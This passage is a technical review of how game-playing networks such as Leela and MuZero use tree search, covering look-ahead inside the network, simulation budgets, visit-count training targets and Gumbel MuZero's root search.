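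The evidence is strong for these puzzles, but they were selected as positions where look-ahead was likely to matter and where Leela succeeded. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent, and the result for the single connection did not hold there. It is still unknown how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

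### Longer lines, and solutions the network discards

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh half-moves of the line). The third move's landing square affected the choice in most types of puzzle. The probe predicted the fourth move's square with low accuracy, though better than chance, and the fourth move seems to be near the network's limit.

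Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two promising lines and found that disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. This is closer to search in the usual sense, since the network seems to represent more than one continuation. But the results varied widely with the pattern of captures, and for some patterns no single attention head mattered much, so the network doesn't seem to use one general procedure for every position.

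Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original tests on those of their puzzles where a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. They found much the same signs of look-ahead, so the network had apparently computed the solution and then discarded it. The probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

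They explain this as a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3 percent of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network played a quiet move instead. To test the explanation, they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. The same adjustment raised the share solved in a general puzzle set from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although the network also failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. Caution presumably helps in most games but hurts in puzzles, which people select for their surprising winning moves.

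A search would have corrected the mistakes. When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on these puzzles, the right move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average. A very short search may not correct them. In one example, a checkmate in two moves, the policy gave the right move a probability of 5.8 percent. Under AlphaZero's basic rule with a constant of 1.25, if the network's top move keeps getting a value of 0.50, the search can't try a move with that prior before the 48th simulation. The value-only player would examine it straight away, because it takes a shallow look at every move. For this kind of error, that can help more than dozens of simulations guided by the prior.

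Miłosz and colleagues report that when the newer Leela network fails a puzzle, the correct move is its second choice 71 percent of the time. A search with a handful of simulations has a fair chance of finding those moves, provided the first choice gets a low evaluation.

Puzzle results are weak evidence of overall strength, though. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of the network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. The evidence for look-ahead comes almost entirely from puzzles, so it can't show how much of the network's roughly 2,300 points depends on looking ahead.

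*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post, disputes that the network searches. Its standard for search is what chess players call calculation, which means carrying out moves in the mind and judging the resulting position. The experiments by Jenner and colleagues don't quite meet that standard. They show that the network represents good future moves and uses them to choose the present one, as it would if it were calculating, but not that it constructs the later position and evaluates it. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise account of how the look-ahead works.

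### Is the prior more than a cache?

If Leela's policy favors the knight sacrifice partly because the network has computed the rook move that follows, "cached" is a poor description of that choice. The network learned how to find such moves during training, but it computed this answer when given the position. This is a serious objection to treating every decision made without a tree as a habit, because some planning may continue inside the network even without the tree's explicit planning.

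That planning is limited in ways that a tree search isn't. The network has 15 layers whether the position is easy or hard, and it can't spend longer on a difficult one. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the newer Leela policy plays out a forced checkmate correctly:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The score falls partly because a longer mate requires more correct moves in a row. But after one correct move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so dividing the mate-in-five score (58.0) by the mate-in-four score (77.2) roughly estimates how often the network finds the first move. The result is about 75 percent, against 99 percent for a mate in two. It is only a rough estimate because the two sets contain different positions. A tree search with enough simulations could continue until it reached checkmate.

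The network's look-ahead also comes from training. The heads that follow knight moves learned how knights move in ordinary chess. If someone changed that rule, AlphaZero's tree search could use the new one as soon as a programmer entered it. The network, even if it can handle positions it has never seen, would presumably keep looking ahead with the old rule until it was retrained. None of these studies tested this.

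The evidence for internal look-ahead also comes from Leela's transformers, so it doesn't show whether the older type of network used in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did anything similar. The 2,130-point gap in Go therefore measures what the tree added to AlphaGo Zero's network, but not how much planning, if any, the network was already doing without it.

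## One trained MuZero network run at different budgets

In AlphaGo Zero's tournament, the network played only without search or with a long search. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran trained MuZero networks for Go and 57 Atari games with a range of search budgets.

### Large gains in Go, small ones in Atari

The Go network trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report in *MuZero*, an article on DeepMind's website, that the network gained more than 1,000 Elo points when they increased its search time from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move. They compare this gain to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. Each doubling of the time added at least 110 points on average. If the search ran at a constant speed, 50 seconds allowed about 400,000 simulations.

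MuZero searches inside its learned model, which was trained to predict only five moves ahead. Long searches go deeper than that, so prediction errors could have built up. In Go they seem to have done little harm, since playing strength rose with thinking time almost exactly as it did for a program that searched with the true rules.

This curve starts at 800 simulations, more than twice the number of actions in Go, so it leaves out small budgets. Schrittwieser and colleagues also ran the Go network with several budgets at different stages of training, and longer searches gave a large advantage throughout.

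The Atari networks were trained with 50 simulations per move. Their average score rose until the acting budget reached 100 simulations, then stayed about level, with a slight fall for much longer searches. But large changes in some games barely affect this average, because each score is a percentage of a human player's and some of these percentages are very high. MuZero's score is 10,748 percent in Alien and 118 percent in Pong. If its Pong score fell to the level of random play, the average over 57 games would drop by only about two percentage points, while a 10 percent fall in Alien would lower it by 19.

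In one Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also tested the network with no search, always taking the action with the highest prior. Search beat the network alone throughout training, but longer searches helped much less than in Go. (DeepMind's article prints a Ms. Pac-Man graph next to the one for Go, but that graph varies the training budget.)

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helps most where precise planning matters. In Go, one wrong move can lose the game, while a player in Ms. Pac-Man can often correct a wrong turn a moment later. They also suggest that MuZero's model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. A better model would help in Ms. Pac-Man if the model's inaccuracy is the problem, but not much if the game needs little planning.

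### Removing the search from a trained agent

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of search in MuZero. Search produces the targets that the policy network learns from, chooses the actions in the training games and so determines what data the agent sees, and chooses the actions when the trained agent is tested. They trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes. The table shows median scores over eight tasks, on a scale where 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

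| Version | Search for learning targets | Search for acting in training | Search for acting in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search in both roles kept about 90 percent of full MuZero's score when it acted on the policy prior alone.

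Two large exceptions don't show up in the median. The next table compares the last two versions, which were trained the same way and differed only in how they acted in tests. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and its scores are the share of puzzles solved. Minipacman is a small imitation of Ms. Pac-Man with random mazes, and Hero is an Atari game set in a mine. Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid are simulated bodies that the agent must balance, make run and make stand up, respectively.

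| Task | With search | Without search | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Cheetah | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 0.97 | 0.85 | 88.1% |
| Humanoid | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Go, 9x9 board | 0.72 | 0.40 | 55.5% |
| Acrobot | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |

The Go scores are the share of games won against Pachi, a conventional Go program that plays at the level of a strong amateur. MuZero won 72 percent of its games with 150 simulations per move and 40 percent without search. By the standard formula, search added about 230 Elo points. That is a much smaller gain than in AlphaGo Zero's tournament, but the board was smaller and the search much shorter.

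Performance fell even more in Acrobot than in Go. The agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright and hold it there, and it earns no reward until the pendulum is close to upright. Small errors in the policy probably matter more there than in Cheetah, where a slightly clumsy stride still earns most of the reward.

These comparisons may slightly exaggerate what search adds. The agents without search sampled their actions from the prior. In the tasks other than Go, full MuZero also sampled its actions, but in proportion to visit counts adjusted by a schedule that increasingly favored the most-visited action. By the end of Atari training, if two actions had received 60 and 40 percent of the visits, MuZero chose them with probabilities of roughly 87 and 13 percent. Always taking the prior's most probable action might have closed part of the gap.

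### What kind of search trains a good prior

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the search used in training and then tested the resulting prior without search. They limited the tree's depth to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, and kept the number of simulations the same.

Depth made little difference in most tasks. Training with a search only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. But Go benefited most consistently from deeper trees, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between depth and strength (1 would mean every increase in depth helped). The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 in Acrobot, Ms. Pac-Man and Sokoban. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper search produced a worse prior.

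Another test used PUCT only near the root and drew moves from the prior further down the tree. This simpler search worked as well as the normal one everywhere except in Go, where using PUCT deeper in the tree seemed to help. The evidence for that exception is limited because it comes from five training runs per setting.

The training budget mattered in all the tasks. More simulations generally produced a stronger prior, although too many made it worse in several tasks. For these budget experiments, the researchers replaced MuZero's usual policy update because visit shares make a poor target when there are few visits. Their substitute target multiplies each action's prior by an exponential function of its value:

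target(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(a) / 0.1)

Suppose two actions have priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and the search values them at 0.3 and 0.5. The new target gives the second action about 83 percent, even if the search visited each action only once. Ordinary MuZero would then give each action 50 percent. The finding that two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pac-Man therefore applies to this modified program, not to MuZero as published.

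### Longer searches and better models

To test the acting budget separately, Hamrick and colleagues ran trained agents for the seven tasks other than Go with up to 625 simulations per move. Full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents with no search. Extra simulations helped a little in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in Minipacman and had no clear effect in the other four tasks. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the normal budget.

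The agents then searched with the exact simulator instead of the learned model. The median gain across the seven tasks was only about 2 points, which suggests that model errors were not the main limit on the search. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations.

Both explanations for Atari may be right, but for different games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the learned model seems to be a serious limit. The doubled score overstates this somewhat, because the simulator contains information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. In most of the other tasks, the prior was already good enough that even searching with an exact model improved on it little.

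A newer test showed a similar split between board games and Atari. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five-in-a-row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, using 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari. They then ran each trained network at many simulation budgets. Play in Go and Gomoku kept improving with more simulations. Pong scores stayed the same at every budget because the agent already had the best possible score. Scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations.

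To see where the learned model went wrong, the researchers trained a decoder, a network that turns the model's internal state back into a picture of the game. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for several moves but were blurry after twenty. In Atari games, small moving objects were the first to degrade. After a number of steps, the ball in Pong or the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man could be blurred or missing, so the search was planning with a model that had partly lost track of them.

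MuZero can still play well with such a model because many of the errors cancel out when the search averages its value estimates. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averages over 15 or 30 successive positions were much more accurate than single estimates. These are the typical depths of the search tree at 400 and at more than 10,000 simulations, respectively.

In Pong the errors tended to be in the same direction, so averaging more positions left the overall error about the same size. The best action still ranks first if every action's value is wrong by the same amount. But overrating some actions more than others can mislead the search, and a longer search has more chances to find an overrated action. A search of two or three simulations avoids the deep, less accurately predicted positions but also averages very few positions.

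These are the most recent tests of MuZero itself. Later work on choosing a search budget, such as *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), uses AlphaZero with an exact simulator, which eliminates model errors.

### Why MuZero's search does best near the prior

AlphaZero's rules are correct for every move, including moves to which the policy network gives very low probability. MuZero learns its model from games it has played, and in those games it mostly chose actions that already had high prior probability, so the model has few examples of other actions to learn from.

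*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this in Breakout and two simpler tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft). From a given position, it compared the reward the model predicted for every possible sequence of four or eight actions with the reward the game gave. In Cart Pole, where the agent can only push left or right, there are 256 sequences of eight actions.

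The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern appeared in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's choices became less varied. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what search can discover, because if the model gives a strong line of play a low score, searching for longer won't reveal that it is strong.

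The researchers then tested planning directly by running searches with the learned model and with the true one. They guided each search with either MuZero's prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network and estimated the value of positions by playing random actions inside the model.

With a uniform prior, planning with MuZero's learned model was somewhat useful in Cart Pole, though much less so than planning with the true model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search with a uniform prior failed completely. The learned model was therefore not good enough for search to find a strong policy without guidance from the learned policy.

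The learned model did better with MuZero's own prior. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a long enough search beat the prior alone, but by much less than with the true model. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never beat the prior.

The learned prior speeds up the search by directing it to promising actions first. That advantage should shrink as the budget grows, because a long search can cover the other actions too. The gap between the learned and uniform priors did shrink quickly with the true model, but not with the learned model, so the learned prior must also help in another way. He et al. argue that it keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict. In Cart Pole, early in training, they found that searches guided by the learned prior stayed closer to it and had smaller prediction errors than searches guided by the uniform prior.

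PUCT's formula shows how a larger budget weakens this protection. Suppose the action with the highest prior has a value of 1 on MuZero's rescaled range, and untried actions count as 0. At 50 simulations, the search can't try an action whose prior is below about 11 percent. At 625 simulations, the cutoff is about 3 percent. The longer search adds actions that the agent has rarely taken, so the model is least reliable for them. The search will drop the ones that the model undervalues and keep most of its visits on the actions with high priors, but the ones that the model overvalues may mislead it.

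This makes the prior harder to replace in MuZero than in AlphaZero, where a longer search can gradually overrule a bad prior because it can follow any move to the correct position. A longer search in MuZero still depends on the prior to avoid the parts of the model that are wrong, so it can miss a good action that the agent has seldom tried.

The experiment makes MuZero's planning look weaker than it is, because the real program uses its value network instead of random play. When He and colleagues ran complete MuZero agents, search clearly beat drawing actions from the prior in all three tasks, including Breakout. The value network may account for much of that gain.

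### When the value network overrules the prior

The value network has a similar problem with unusual actions. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search that ignores the prior. It tries every action at one depth before going deeper, then plays the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the exact simulator.

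Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations checks each action once and picks the one that looks best. This is essentially the value-only player that beat the policy-only player in the chess tests, but in Sokoban it did much worse than the prior alone.

Hamrick and colleagues think that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes, and a breadth-first search tries all of those actions. It isn't clear why the chess networks don't have this problem. Perhaps the difference between a good and a bad chess move is often obvious, such as a lost queen, while one bad push in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable but barely change the board.

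The learned values and the learned policy can therefore differ greatly in quality for the same decision. In a task like Sokoban, a very short PUCT search is safer than a short breadth-first search because the prior limits which values the search uses.

Better search also couldn't make up for a network trained on too little variety. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. The exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and scores didn't start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Even with the simulator, the agents scored far below an agent trained directly on the new type of maze. Their search was still guided by a policy and value function learned on the old mazes.

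### Does the network do almost all of the work?

Some people conclude from results like these that almost all of the playing strength comes from the network. In their view, the tree search occasionally corrects the network by looking a few moves ahead and finding that its top-ranked move is a blunder, and a network trained for longer could learn to avoid the blunder without searching.

Critics reply that the MuZero paper never tested its Go or chess networks without search, and they appear to be right. Its published comparison with the raw policy network uses Ms. Pac-Man, a game where search adds little, so it can't show how well the Go network would play alone. The AlphaGo Zero network was tested without search and lost most of its strength.

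Hamrick and colleagues' result on the 9x9 board also favours the critics, because a fall from 72 to 40 percent of games won is too large if search only makes occasional corrections. But their network was small and trained for only 100,000 steps, so the result is a poor guide to what the full-size MuZero network could do on a 19x19 board.

In Go, MuZero gained over 1,000 points after the first 800 simulations. This doesn't fit another argument for the network, that most of the benefit of search comes from the first few simulations. That may be true in many Atari games.

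The claim that longer training could replace search is more plausible, but it is about what a future network could do. The newer Leela network from 2026 partly supports it, but search still makes even that network stronger.

Much of the trained network's performance without search comes from the search used during training. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, the typical agent kept about 90 percent of its score when it stopped searching, but the version that never used more than one step of search, even in training, reached only 47 percent. Work by He and colleagues suggests that learning to predict several steps ahead may also give MuZero better policy and value networks, even if the agent gains little from planning with the model afterwards.

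The task is a better guide to how an agent will perform with a very small acting budget than any average across tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the agent scores almost as well with no search, and a longer search can even lower its score. In Go and Acrobot, the policy prior alone is much weaker than the full agent.

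## MuZero trained on few simulations

Most of the networks described so far learned from fairly long searches, and experimenters later shortened only the searches used for acting. Using few simulations in training can do more damage, because the policy prior learns from searches that examined only a few actions and can come to assign little probability to good actions that those searches never tried.

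### How short searches reinforce the prior

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero's training as a loop in which planning and learning improve each other. This works only if the search improves on the network's own predictions.

A search with few simulations mostly visits the actions that the prior favours. Its visit counts become the training target, so the network learns to favour those actions more strongly, and the next search visits them even more often. An action with no visits gets a target of zero, however good it is.

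This can happen quickly, as in the four-move example from the PUCT trace, where the best move has a prior of only 5 percent. Suppose the training budget is eight simulations and the network learns each target exactly.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Prior at the start | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| After one round | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
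| After two rounds | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| After three rounds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first search gives six visits to move 1 and two to move 2, so the other two moves drop to zero at once. Two rounds later the network always plays move 1. This raises the average value of its choices from 0.4975 to 0.50, but the best move is worth 0.90.

With 100 simulations, the same loop raises move 4's prior. The search visits the move seven times, which gives it a target of 7 percent. With that as its prior, the next search first visits move 4 a little past the halfway point and gives it more than 40 percent of the visits. In this example, 98 simulations is the smallest budget at which move 4's share of the visits exceeds its prior.

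Real training is slower. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores, and each training step changes an action's score in proportion to the target minus the current probability. For move 4 that difference is 0 − 0.05, so its score falls a little every time the network trains on this position, regardless of the move's value. But the network uses the same weights for every position, so a move that the search skips here can regain some probability from similar positions where the search did try it.

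*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes how some programs raise the visit counts to a power before using them as a target. This makes the target sharper or flatter, but a move with no visits still gets a target of zero. The random noise that AlphaZero-type programs add to the prior during training helps more. In the lucky draw described earlier, move 4 would get the last two of the eight visits, for a target of 25 percent. Such a draw would have to occur in about one search in five to keep the move's average target at 5 percent.

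He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model is less accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes. This creates a second such loop, because even when a later search tries a neglected action, it may estimate the action's value badly.

### What is wrong with visit counts

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* blames the way AlphaZero turns a search into a policy, and names three defects of visit counts.

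They respond slowly to discoveries, as the long wait before move 4 became the most visited move showed.

The policy targets are also coarse. With five simulations, every action's share of the visits is a multiple of 20 percent, so an action that should get 7 percent gets either 0 or 20. With two simulations, shares can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Two actions with nearly equal values can therefore get very different targets.

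The third defect drives the loop above. Training can improve the prior only for actions that the search has tried at least once. Hamrick and colleagues replaced visit-count targets in their budget experiments because of problems like these.

### The policy that the visits approximate

The ideal compromise between the prior and the search's values, which the visit shares approximate, has an exact definition in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. It is the policy y that maximises:

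Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the average value of the actions under y, using the search's estimates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if y equals the prior P and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets how much closeness to the prior counts against value:

λ = c√N / (A + N)

Here c is the exploration constant, N the number of simulations and A the number of actions. The divergence becomes infinite if y gives zero probability to an action that the prior allows. The ideal policy therefore never rules out such an action, whereas visit counts often do.

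The solution has a simple form:

y(a) = λP(a) / (u − Q(a))

The number u is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard point out that this is essentially the policy at which every action has the same PUCT score, and that u is that shared score. This explains why the visits approach it. Each simulation goes to the action with the highest score and thereby lowers that score, so the scores gradually level out. The 2020 paper also proves that PUCT always selects an action whose share of the visits is at or below its ideal share. (For this purpose it counts one extra visit for every action.)

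After eight simulations of the four-move example, with untried moves still valued at 0, the ideal policy gives the moves about 70, 24, 4 and 2 percent, while visit counts give them 75, 25, 0 and 0. Move 4 still loses probability under the ideal policy because the search has no evidence in its favour, but its probability stays above zero, so a later search can find it.

The result depends heavily on the value the program assigns to untried moves. If that value is 0.50, about the same as for the moves it has tried, the ideal policy gives move 4 slightly over 5 percent, and that move's prior no longer falls.

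### How close the visits get

The table gives λ for an exploration constant of 1.25 and the limit mentioned earlier, (A − 1)/(A + N), on how far an action's visit share can be from its ideal share.

| | Actions | Simulations | Largest possible error | Weight on the prior, λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 18 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Atari | 18 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Go | 362 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Go | 362 | 800 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

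This limit counts one extra visit per action, which AlphaZero's training target leaves out, so it doesn't apply exactly to that target. Suppose the ideal policy gives all its probability to one of 18 actions and all five simulations go there. With the extra visits, that action's share is 6/23, or 26 percent, so the error is the full 74 points that the limit allows. AlphaZero's target gives the action 100 percent and has no error. The limit also assumes that the ideal policy stays fixed during the search, but in practice it changes as new values come in.

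By the paper's formula, λ, the weight on the prior, rises until N equals A and then falls. The last column of the table therefore contradicts the paper's remark that λ is a decreasing function of N. With 18 actions, λ is slightly lower at 5 simulations than at 50. In Go, λ at 2 simulations is about one sixth of its value at 800. Frankston and Howard use a simpler weight, c/√N, which falls from the start because they drop the extra visit per action.

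When N is smaller than A, the search relies on the prior mainly through which actions it visits and how the program values the rest. Suppose that in a two-simulation search in Go, the prior gives its favourite move 30 percent, both simulations go to that move and return 0.50, and every untried move counts as 0. With λ at 0.005, the ideal policy gives the favourite about 99 percent. The formula's result depends almost entirely on the values, but the search does not rely less on the prior, because the prior decided which move would get a value above 0.

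This also limits how much the ideal policy can help. It makes better use of the values a search has found, but it can't provide values for hundreds of moves the search never tried.

### Ms. Pac-Man on five simulations

The paper tests a version of MuZero that uses the ideal policy in three places: as the training target, and for choosing actions both in the game and inside the tree. It compares this version with ordinary MuZero in Ms. Pac-Man, with eight training runs per setting.

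At 50 simulations per move, the modified program did only marginally better. At five, both programs did worse than at 50, but the modified one learned much faster and reached a much higher score. Its results also varied less from run to run. The gap narrowed as the number of simulations increased, and the two programs were roughly level from about 24.

The researchers tuned the settings for ordinary MuZero and reused them for the modified version, which gave ordinary MuZero an advantage. They also adjusted the number of game-playing processes so that every simulation budget produced the same number of frames per second. The five-simulation agents therefore did badly with about as much experience as the others, but much less computation per move.

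The researchers then tested each change separately. At five simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target, and the other two changes helped a little. At 50 simulations, the gain was smaller and came mostly from the change inside the tree, while the new target made no noticeable difference. This is plausible because positions deep in the tree get few visits even in a long search.

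This is good evidence that visit-count targets were a large part of MuZero's problem at five simulations. But the modified program still did better with 50 simulations than with five, so the new target did not remove the problem entirely.

The results were similar in Cheetah Run, where the agent controls a simulated running body through six joints. Each joint has five settings, which makes more than 15,000 combinations, but the program chose each joint's setting separately and so had only 30 options to compare. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary MuZero's score depended heavily on the number of simulations, while the modified version scored well at every number tested. With enough simulations, both reached the same level. Each configuration was run only three times, so small differences in score mean little.

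### Why MuZero could learn from six simulations

In the original MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man networks with different numbers of simulations per move and found that six were enough to learn an effective policy quickly. They called this surprising because the game has eight possible actions, so the search couldn't try each one even once.

The conflict is partly a matter of emphasis. Networks trained with more simulations scored much higher in the same experiment, and the 2020 paper cites that graph as evidence that small budgets hurt MuZero. The network learned something useful from training with six simulations, but much less than it would have learned with a longer search.

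The two experiments also tested their agents differently. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested every network with 50 simulations per move, however few it had trained with. With 50 simulations, the search can try all eight actions and correct some of the prior's mistakes. In the five-simulation experiment, the scores appear to come from the training games, so those agents also chose their moves with only five simulations. Neither paper tested its low-budget networks both ways, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results this explains.

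The 2020 experiments also used smaller networks than the original MuZero, and these networks saw only the last four frames of the game instead of 32. The experiments ran on four or eight graphics processors, while the original MuZero used hardware equivalent to about 64 of the same type.

Six simulations is only slightly fewer than the eight actions in Ms. Pac-Man. MuZero did badly with very small budgets when it was the baseline in the later Gumbel MuZero experiments, but those included Go, which has 82 actions even on a small board. Ms. Pac-Man can also be learned with little search, since two simulations were enough for the modified version of MuZero that Hamrick and colleagues trained.

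Other Atari games respond differently, so a result from one game is weak evidence about the rest. *MiniZero* (2023) tested a Gumbel version of MuZero that increased the number of simulations from 2 to 50 during training, with the same total computation as a constant 18. In Gravitar, training with fewer simulations worked better than training with more. In Asterix, Private Eye and Surround, the early training on very few simulations was wasted.

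### Two simulations in Go, and four

Newer evidence from Go suggests that the range of simulation budgets at which training goes wrong can be very narrow. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaZero on a 9x9 board with 2 to 64 simulations per move. All versions got the same total number of simulations, so those with shorter searches trained on more positions. The table shows how often each version beat a fixed opponent. The paper's learning curves come from agents playing without search, and the figures in the table probably do too.

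| Simulations per move in training | After 800 million simulations | After 1.6 billion | After 4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 79% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 60% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 34% | 72% |

The two-simulation version stopped improving after 1.6 billion simulations, although its training ran three times that long. By the end it had searched about 2.4 billion positions, compared with 75 million for the 64-simulation version, but it was still much weaker because the extra positions did not make up for its poor training targets.

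Four simulations were enough to reach 85 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the training budget must exceed the number of actions. One possible reason is that a two-simulation search visits the prior's favourite move first, so any other move can at most tie with it at one visit each. With three or more simulations, another move can get more visits than the favourite. Ota and colleagues did not test this explanation or record which moves lost probability during training.

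Ota and colleagues tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 simulations on the full 19x19 board. Learning was most efficient with 16, far fewer than the number of actions. AlphaZero's original 800 simulations per move may still produce a stronger player in the end, since the team had far less computation and was measuring efficiency.

Their own program, KLENT, uses no search during training. Its network estimates a value for every action, and its training target combines those values with the prior. If the value estimates in the four-move example were exact, this target would raise the probability of move 4 from 5 percent to about 69 percent in one round. On the 9x9 board, KLENT won 89 percent of its games after 800 million position evaluations, and AlphaZero needed about four to five times as many evaluations to reach that level.

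So a network can learn a strong policy without search if its training target gives every action a sensible value and it keeps trying different actions. KLENT includes a term that rewards varied play, and removing it lowered performance in all five games tested. Without the term, the win rate in Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi, rose to 75 percent and then declined as the policy became almost deterministic. KLENT's values also come from a network, and they may be poor for rarely chosen actions, as MuZero's were in Sokoban.

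## Gumbel MuZero: choosing well from two simulations

Suppose a program can take three actions, worth 0, 0 and 1, and its prior gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. It has time for two simulations. If it tries the two likeliest actions and plays the better one, it earns 0, because it never tries the third. If it skips the search and draws an action from the prior, it earns 0.2 on average, so in this example searching with two simulations is worse than not searching.

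Danihelka and colleagues use this example to motivate their new search. Both values that the search finds are exactly right, so the only fault is in which actions it tries. Drawing two different actions at random from the prior and playing the better one does better, earning about 0.486 on average. Action 3 comes up on the first draw 20 percent of the time. If the first draw is action 1, the second is action 3 with probability 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent. If the first draw is action 2, that probability is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29 percent. Weighted by how often they occur, these two cases add 20 and 8.6 percentage points, for a total of 48.6 percent.

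The two actions have to be different. Two independent draws would include action 3 only 36 percent of the time, because the second draw often repeats the first.

Gumbel MuZero turns this idea into a full search. Gumbel AlphaZero uses the same search in games where the program has the rules.

### From random noise to a move

The search takes four steps at the root:

1. **Add noise.** For each action, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with about 95 percent of its values between −1.3 and 3.7. It adds this number to the logarithm of the action's prior.
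2. **Pick the candidates.** It keeps the actions with the highest sums. In Go it keeps as many as it has simulations, up to 16.
3. **Simulate.** It divides the simulations among the candidates and drops the weaker ones along the way.
4. **Choose.** It adds a scaled value estimate to each remaining candidate's sum and plays the action with the highest total.

The first two steps work because of a property of the Gumbel distribution. The action with the highest sum is an exact random draw from the prior. The actions with the two highest sums are an exact draw of two different actions, and the same holds for any larger number.

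The final score of an action a is:

score(a) = g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + N_max) × s × Q(a)

Here g(a) is the noise, P(a) the prior, Q(a) the estimated value on a scale from 0 to 1, and N_max the visit count of the most visited action. The scale s is 1 in Go and chess and 0.1 in Atari. With one visit per candidate, the multiplier on the value is therefore 51 in Go and 5.1 in Atari.

The table follows one possible draw of the noise through the three-action example, with two simulations and the Go scaling.

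| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the prior | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.80 | −0.40 | 1.30 |
| Sum | 0.11 | −1.60 | −0.31 |
| Value found | 0 | not tried | 1 |
| Final score | 0.11 | – | 50.69 |

Without a search, the agent would have selected action 1 with this draw of the noise. The search also tries action 3 and finds that it is worth more, so the agent plays action 3.

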